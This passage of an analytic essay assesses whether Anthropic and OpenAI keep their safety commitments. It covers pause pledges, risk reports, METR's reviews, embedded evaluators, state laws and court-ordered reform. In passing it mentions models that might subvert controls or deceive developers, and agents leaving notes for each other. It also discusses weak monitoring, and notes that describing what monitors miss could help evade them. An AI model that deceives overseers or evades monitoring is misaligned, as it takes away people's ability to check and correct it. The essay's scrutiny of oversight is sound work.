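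The net cost of a safety measure is hard to work out because the measure can also benefit the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. If he is right, responsible practices attract staff, and sometimes customers, so they cost less than they seem to.

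Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin listed actions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's principles, such as dropping its promise to pause and sending Congress a draft bill that would have overridden much state law. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices, including support for California's AI safety law and strict filters against biological misuse. Mowshowitz agrees that these were sacrifices but thinks that circumstances forced Anthropic to make several of them.

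Both men picked their examples, so neither list shows how often Anthropic keeps a promise that has become expensive. A fair record would start with every promise the company had made. Suppose it had made 40, and had kept all 30 that never became expensive and 7 of the 10 that did. It could truthfully say that it had kept 37 of its 40 promises, or 93%, but the hospital's concern is the expensive ones, and the company kept only 70% of those.

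### Revision or broken promise?

A company that never changed its rules would also be at fault. If testers invent a better weapons test, the company ought to drop the old one. Four questions help to tell a justified revision from a broken promise:

1. Did the company say beforehand that it might change the rule, and in what circumstances?
2. Did it announce and explain the change, including the parts that critics would dislike?
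3. Did it follow its own procedure for making changes?
4. Did it make the change before the rule began to bind, that is, before the rule required something the company wanted to avoid?

If the company replaces its weapons test when no launch is due, gets the board's approval and publishes a comparison of the two tests, it has revised its policy. But if it deletes the test from its framework the night before a launch because the engineer is ill, it has broken its promise, even if the board approves and the company publishes the new text before releasing the model.

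Timing is the most revealing of the four, because a company can meet the others with little more than paperwork. But managers can often see months ahead that a rule will soon become inconvenient, so an early change may have the same motive as a late one. It also helps to know how close the rule was to constraining the company.

A company could also pass on all four counts and still lower its standards a little every year, because the questions are about whether it dealt fairly with the people who relied on the rule, not whether the new rule is safe enough. A promise is also weaker from the start if the company keeps the right to change it, just as a tenant gains little from a landlord's promise never to raise the rent if the landlord can change that promise.

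### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. According to the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety work cannot keep up.

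The first known breach was minor. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Version 2.0 of the policy, published at the same time, lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. The timing looks bad because the three-month limit had already begun to constrain the company, but Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a lapse that outsiders would probably never have discovered.

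A more serious change came in May 2025. The policy's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. On 14 May Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic had recorded the change in the policy's public changelog, but Ryan Greenblatt, among others, criticised it for loosening a requirement just before it took effect. Stopping a determined insider is extremely difficult, which is a fair defence of the change, but it also means that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver, and it corrected this only when the standard was about to apply.

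The largest change was version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy defined levels of capability, specified the measures that would keep the risk acceptable at each level, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not meet them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do on its own. Anthropic promises to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some with outside review. An appendix on competitors keeps a weaker form of the pause. Anthropic would still delay a dangerous model if it had a significant lead over its rivals, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has one.

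Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its main argument for dropping the pause was that if careful companies stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may become less safe. This is a serious argument, but every company can make it, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

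Anthropic had given some warning of the change. The policy always allowed revisions, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the 2024 version that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Critics reply that most readers took the promise to be unconditional, and that Anthropic could have put the condition in the main text. The company explained the change openly and at length. Its procedure requires the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. But Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand.

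The timing is again awkward, because less than three weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the next danger level. The old rule had not yet forced a pause, but following it seemed likely to become expensive.

Version 3.0 is best described as the open withdrawal of a promise. That is more honest than secretly breaking one, but it is little comfort to an engineer who joined Anthropic because of its promise to pause. Kirby ranks promises above purpose, so on his view a good argument about competitors does not justify withdrawing one. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Amodei replied to Calvin that Anthropic needed the flexibility.

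Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for loosening its rules shortly before they would have constrained it. Staff examine a rule most closely when they are about to apply it, so they notice its faults then. But if the company were only correcting faults, it would also find some rules too weak and tighten them just as late. Anyone judging Anthropic's motives could count how many of the late changes in its changelogs loosened rules and how many tightened them.

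### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 as a "beta" version. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, including persuasion, and did not allow the release of a model that was still high-risk after safeguards. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company stopped specifically testing for persuasion, in which its recent models had already reached medium risk, one level below the rating that would have blocked a release.

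OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse. There is a case for treating persuasion differently from weapons, because a persuasive model can also do good. Fortune (2025) mentions research in which conversations with chatbots made people question conspiracy theories. OpenAI's handling of another change is harder to defend. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose), and that this was missing from its published list of changes.

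The revision also added a clause saying that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another company releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI says that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It says it would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

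Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Fortune that the companies' race to the bottom was speeding up. A defender can say that if OpenAI uses the clause, it will have warned people in advance, which is more honest than promising to hold firm and then giving way.

The conditions are less protective than they sound if several companies have similar clauses. Suppose a reckless company's model has a 5% chance of causing severe harm in a year, and four other companies' models have a 1% chance each. If the risks are independent, the chance of harm from at least one model is

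1 − (0.95 × 0.99⁴) ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. Each of the four then relaxes its safeguards until its own risk is 3%. Every one of them is still more careful than the reckless company, and can argue that two extra percentage points make little difference beside the existing danger. But the combined risk is now about 16%.

The clause also makes the framework weaker evidence about OpenAI's character. The commercial pressure to drop safeguards is greatest when a competitor has just launched without them, and OpenAI has said it may lower its own in that situation.

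Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Some companies now have a separate document for their legal duties. OpenAI's covers models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. Calvin criticised Anthropic's for containing no binding rules on internal use. If a company promises more in its voluntary framework than in its legal one, whether it keeps the extra promises will be good evidence of its character, because it could drop them without breaking the law.

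### Scoring the companies

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing their models and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025) scored each company against a rubric based on these commitments, using public evidence of what the company had done. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six companies all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

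Good security is expensive, so this could mean that companies neglect the promises that cost the most to keep. But companies also have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret, and one that guards its weights well without disclosing how gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected. The commitments were also often vague, so the researchers had to decide what counted as keeping them, and the White House had not set up a way to monitor them. OpenAI's 83% therefore measures what outsiders could see it had done, not the share of its promises it kept.

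The July edition of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct at nine companies. Outside experts grade the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public information and the companies' survey answers. The grades follow the American school system, in which an A is worth 4.0 points and an F 0. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. The table gives the results for the other five.

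| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
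| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition, but it missed another C+ by only 0.02 points, so the drop means little. The index reviewers' comments on pausing are more informative. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic's framework still received the best grade of the nine, but that shows only that the reviewers thought the others were worse.

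The index depends heavily on experts' judgement, and the institute that publishes it is not neutral, since it campaigns for companies to slow down. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, so a company can score well by publishing a lot. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. The scores also do not separate promises that a company has kept against its own interests from promises that have never been tested.

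### What METR read and the public could not

Anthropic gave up its firm promise to pause and promised more openness instead, so it now matters a great deal that its risk reports are candid. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this claim for METR, the evaluator that also investigated the Hugging Face attack. They read the internal version of the report but had no wider access to the company.

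Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues also found that the internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A hospital that read only the public report would therefore have been too reassured. Anthropic had a plausible reason to withhold the examples, because describing what the monitors miss could help someone evade them. But it could have told readers that the missing examples made the monitoring look worse,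 without describing them.

Anthropic's treatment of the review counts in its favour. It had the right to block publication or remove any part of the text, and it did neither. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, also lists several embarrassing incidents that Anthropic disclosed there, including one in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Still, readers learn less from a published review when the company could have blocked it, because they never see the reviews that companies block.

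METR published two further assessments on 5 November, this time with much more access. They concerned the use of AI to speed up AI research, which could make models dangerous faster than people can test them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had objected in May that the previous report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject.

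For the second assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and say how much they mattered.

One difference between the public and private wording became known anyway. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just below 2, adding that this was more likely too high than too low but that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have assumed a much lower factor, such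 as 1.3.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes since the previous report, which again raises the question of timing. A company may have good reasons to redefine a threshold, and the new one may be stricter. But if its models may already have crossed the old one, it should publish a full comparison of the two thresholds.

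### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He explained that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and needed the six weeks mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut and that the company would wait longer if necessary.

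Amodei presented the delay as voluntary. If Anthropic really did more than it had promised, this is conduct that Konzelmann Ziv looks for in a virtuous institution. The strength of this evidence depends on how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one stage of the work while its research continued.

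In another of Amodei's measures, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help make later models more capable. This could achieve more than Anthropic's one-time delay to pretraining because the wait would apply to one model after another. Lifland estimates that keeping it up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

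The delay can be good evidence of character even if it benefits the public only slightly, just as someone who gives their last £10 to a hospital shows a good deal about themselves even though the money does little for the hospital. But if, as Lifland estimates, the delay hardly changes when Anthropic reaches the next level of capability, the company may fall less far behind its competitors than "six weeks" suggests. It could still lose sales if its model comes out six weeks late and a competitor's comes out on time.

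Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether this was the normal gap between two training runs, when the company would use its computers for later stages of training. Another commenter thought an employee would probably expose a fake pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz repeats that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that outsiders can't always tell when it had no choice.

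These doubts weaken the evidence without destroying it. In the hospital's calculation, an expensive sacrifice raised its confidence from 50% to 80%, because a company with no real commitment would make it only 20% of the time. If such a company would delay training half the time, perhaps because it had a gap in its schedule or wanted to please legislators, the figure rises only to

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.50) ≈ 0.62

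or 62%. Anthropic's records could narrow this down. They would show when it had planned to start before it decided to wait, and what its computers did in the meantime. Evaluators who work inside the company might be able to check.

Even a genuine sacrifice is only one act, and it may reflect Amodei's character more than Anthropic's. In February the company dropped a rule that could have forced it to pause, and left its leaders to decide when to do so. They used that freedom well in November, but another chief executive could use it differently without breaking any promise.

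If the security work is still unfinished in January, Anthropic will have to choose between delaying again and starting below its own standard. A second delay would be stronger evidence than the first that it keeps its safety policies, particularly if a competitor had launched a better model by then and the new shareholders were complaining.

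## Which reforms change the organisation and not only its staff?

A reform changes the organisation itself if it would keep working after the people who introduced it had left. Anthropic's six-week delay does not meet this standard, because it depended on a decision by the company's present leaders. At the invented company, dismissing the release manager would not meet it either. A release system that blocks a model's publication until somebody uploads the weapons test result might meet it, provided the next manager cannot switch the block off.

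### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause of the failure | Remedy | At the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| One person's dishonesty | Dismissal or a different post | Remove a manager who knowingly ticked a false box |
| One person's lack of skill | Training | Retrain a tester who misreads results |
| Missing authority | Power to stop the work | Let the tester block a release |
| Bad incentives | Different targets or pay | End bonuses that depend on the launch date |
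| Missing information | A route for warnings and a duty to answer them | Have the safety team report every skipped test to the board |
| No barrier | A step that nobody can skip unnoticed | Make the release software demand the result |

The idea behind the barrier dates back to at least 1915. Kroll and colleagues quote advice from that year that a factory machine should not run until the worker has taken any step that safety depends on. Training helps people remember a step, but a barrier works even when they forget it.

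Treating a systemic failure as an individual lapse leaves the cause in place. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who was supposed to take over if the software failed. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person like this, who absorbs the blame for a larger system's failure. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention, so a different driver might also have failed to notice her.

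Unfair punishment also deprives the organisation of information. Suppose three people notice a fault, and each has a 60% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the company hears about the fault 94% of the time. If they see a colleague lose her job over something anyone would have done, and each one's chance of reporting falls to 30%, the company hears about the fault only 66% of the time.

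The opposite mistake is to rewrite the rules because of one dishonest person. If a tester invents results and the company responds by adding five boxes to the form, the tester can invent those entries too, and everyone else has more to fill in. Some forms probably grow this way until staff tick the last boxes without reading them, so a systemic remedy for one person's lapse can help cause a systemic failure.

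### One checklist, two results

A surgical checklist closely resembles the invented company's release form, so it is a good test of whether a written procedure can change an organisation. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items. The surgical team stops to go through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Its members confirm the patient's identity and where to operate, check whether the patient has had antibiotics, introduce themselves by name and count the needles and sponges.

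Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) tried the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle, Amman and Manila. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% (about 56 patients) to 0.8% (about 32), and the major complication rate fell from 11% to 7%. Chance alone would rarely produce changes this large.

The Canadian province of Ontario then pushed all its hospitals to adopt a checklist, and from July 2010 made them report publicly how often they used it. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared 109,341 operations in the three months before adoption with 106,370 in the three months after, at 101 hospitals. Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

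Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that many teams had probably not actually used the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance, which seems implausible given the results of the eight-hospital study. There, local leaders had trained the staff and researchers were watching, yet teams carried out all six measured safety steps for only 57% of patients, up from 34%.

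Ontario also had less room to improve. Its death rate was already less than half the original study's, partly because its data included low-risk day surgery. At the original study's four hospitals in richer countries, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

The first study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so any other improvement during those months would have looked like an effect of the checklist. The hospitals had also agreed to take part, and staff may have been more careful because they knew about the study.

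Checklists may still have had a worthwhile benefit in Ontario, although the result rules out anything like the halving of deaths in the first study. Its margin of error runs from a cut of about 20% in the odds of death to a rise of 3%. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

Later studies suggest that the way a hospital introduces the checklist matters. In a Norwegian trial, researchers randomly chose the order in which surgical departments at two hospitals started using it, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme that helped them adapt the checklist and train their teams. Their death rate after inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in three years, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose slightly. The hospitals that finished the programme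 may have been better at changing how they worked, but that would also suggest that the same checklist works better in some organisations than in others.

A regulator can easily require a checklist and count how many hospitals have one. Ontario's reform was a complete success by that measure, but the count doesn't show whether hospitals changed how they work. Reforms at AI companies carry the same risk because they are easier to announce than to observe. For each reform, it helps to ask what it changes inside the company and who could undo it.

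### Evaluators inside the company

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed outside audits and the sharing of incidents so that outsiders could check AI companies' claims. It observes that passengers trust aircraft because of the laws, norms and institutions that keep flying safe, rather than manufacturers' publicity. For years afterwards, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier, and that such tests could not have caught it. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures, controls and norms around a model as much as on the model itself.

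In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started with METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

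EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in certain predefined categories, and it decides what falls into those categories. These terms are still better than those of the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which Anthropic could have blocked.

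OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a contractor's job than an assessment (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

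| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, records and staff | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories | OpenAI can request it for confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
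| Right to explain limits | Can disclose redactions and how much they mattered | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Can say what access OpenAI refused and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |
| Notable restriction | Anthropic decides what counts as sensitive | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

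Some of OpenAI's restrictions on publishing would have mattered in July. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, so Transluce could not have published its results about that model. If an on-call employee had told Apollo about the advice to let the test continue, Apollo would have needed OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before publishing it. Requiring confirmation has some merit, because employees can be wrong and may speak more freely if they know their remarks will be checked before publication. Apollo can also say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

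OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks the company is retreating from what Altman pledged. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment with broader access in early 2027, which will help to show whether he is right.

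It matters how many people an evaluator can talk to. METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. Fifteen interviews may well be enough for a question about research speed, but not for finding an incident that few people know about. If one employee in 50 knows about it, and would mention it if asked, fifteen interviews with randomly chosen staff have a 26% chance of finding it:

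1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.26

A hundred interviews would have an 87% chance. If the company chooses who may speak, the chance could be anything, including zero.

Embedded evaluators therefore mainly change what outsiders know and have little direct effect on who decides. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that they may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that its people have close social ties to Anthropic's, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. This makes Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners misleading, because examiners have legal authority and a bank cannot make them leave.

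Gyges is right about authority, but publicity also puts some pressure on a company. If Anthropic dismissed METR after a critical report, customers, staff and legislators would notice. That pressure is weaker when the company can quietly narrow the next assessment or withhold evidence from the public, as it did with most of what METR found most informative about research speed. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where they are taking its word.

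Taking an evaluator's word also has drawbacks. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements they cannot inspect. Companies also rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to prove false. An evaluator can easily check whether the invented company ran its weapons test, but she has much less to check when the company says "our monitoring is adequate".

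Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes directly to that committee. This could change OpenAI's structure more than Transluce's published report does, because directors who otherwise depend on managers for information will have a second source. But the pilot lasts six weeks, and the committee will need such a source every year.

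### A trust and a foundation

Both companies have bodies that are supposed to put a public mission above profit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust consists of people with no financial stake in the company, who hold a special class of shares. Anthropic designed the trust to gradually gain the power to choose a majority of the directors. This changes how authority is distributed, whoever runs the company. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Now that Anthropic has listed its shares, it matters more how large that supermajority must be and who has enough votes to reach it.

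Anthropic's policy required it to consult the trust before it dropped its promise to pause, but outsiders do not know whether any trustee objected. Publishing the trustees' advice on such changes, even after a delay, would show whether they act as a check.

OpenAI's equivalent is a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Under the restructuring of October 2025, the foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can still delay releases. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated these terms before allowing the restructuring, so OpenAI would find it hard to abandon them quietly. However, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect, and people who have just approved a launch are poorly placed to review it.

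OpenAI's history also shows how a formal power can fail. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The board had the legal authority to do this, but it had not explained its decision well enough to keep the staff's support. Removing a chief executive is also a drastic way to settle a disagreement. A power to delay one model for a month is easier to use, and staff are more likely to accept it.

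### What the state laws add

A company can drop voluntary reforms whenever it wants, but three American states have now made some of these reforms compulsory for the largest developers. The table gives the status of these requirements in early December 2026.

| Law | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
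| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Registration open; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |

Mandatory incident reports should make it harder for companies to look good only by saying little. If every company has to report, none can gain an advantage by staying silent. But California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The notes that OpenAI's agents left for each other in May 2026 would almost certainly not have qualified. Aviation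 authorities learn a lot from reports of near misses, which a law that covers mostly disasters leaves out.

SB 53's whistleblower protection has a similar gap. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe there is a serious danger. It protects what they disclose to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to deal with the problem, but not what they disclose to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who gives METR the same information may have to rely on another law or the company's own rules for protection. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep their directors informed about the reports it receives.

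If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them without the report. This is a legal version of the removal test, and it puts the burden of proof on the company, which holds the records.

The maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act is $1 million. The act's full duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so that fine is less than 0.2% of what any of them earns in a year. They will probably worry more about the embarrassment of an official finding than about the fine.

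The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier AI companies. How much these audits achieve will depend partly on who chooses and pays the auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. Many of the same auditing firms became more honest when their incentives changed.

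A company cannot repeal a state law, but it can lobby for a federal law that overrides it, as Anthropic did with its draft bill. Such a law would benefit the public if it set higher standards than the states do, but lower standards would reduce the companies' duties everywhere at once.

### Can a court reform a company's character?

In *Clockwork Corporations* (2018), the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis discusses a deeper problem with fines. A company can treat a small fine as a business expense, but a fine or conviction severe enough to match a large corporate crime may destroy the company, along with the jobs of people who did nothing wrong. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed around the time of its 2002 conviction, which the Supreme Court later overturned. Prosecutors know that severe punishment carries this risk, so they often agree not to pursue a company that pays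 and promises to improve. As a result, the threat of severe punishment can lead to companies being punished too lightly.

Diamantis proposes that punishment should aim to reform the company's character. Courts would identify the policies, incentives and habits that led to the crime, order the company to change them, and supervise the changes until they were complete. Philosophers have long been wary of this aim for human offenders, because a state that tries to remake someone's personality fails to respect them as a person. Diamantis thinks this objection has little force for companies, because a company has no inner life to violate and a court can change its reporting lines but not a person's desires. The theory does not require companies to be full moral agents.

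One objection is that courts cannot observe character. A judge sees policies, training records and sworn statements, all of which a company can produce without changing how it works. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly perfect use of their checklists, and a company under a court's supervision has an even stronger reason to report compliance. Judges also know little about running an AI company and might order changes that make it worse.

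Boeing's case gives some support to this worry. In 2021, after the two crashes of its 737 MAX, the company agreed with federal prosecutors to strengthen its compliance programme, but the agreement did not provide for an independent monitor. In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. That May, the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up and enforce the programme. Diamantis could reply that this was a bargain between prosecutors and a company, and that he wants something stricter. But his version would still need a monitor who could tell whether a programme was working or existed only on paper.

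Courts can, however, check a company's behaviour without seeing its character directly. If a company skipped a test because nobody could block the release, a court can order it to give the tester that power, then check what happened the next time the tester objected. This makes Diamantis's proposal more modest, because the court would reform particular dispositions rather than a whole character. California's suit against OpenAI is civil, but it also asks a court to order changes in how the company works, so it may show early on how well judges can do this.

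### Culture is not a part to install

Kroll and colleagues warned in *Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July 2026, that a safety culture "is not an instrument to be deployed". They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who criticised engineers for treating culture like an operating system to be installed. Culture grows out of an organisation's history and how power is distributed within it. It affects which actions seem legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one, but whether the override stands depends on what the airline has decided to accept.

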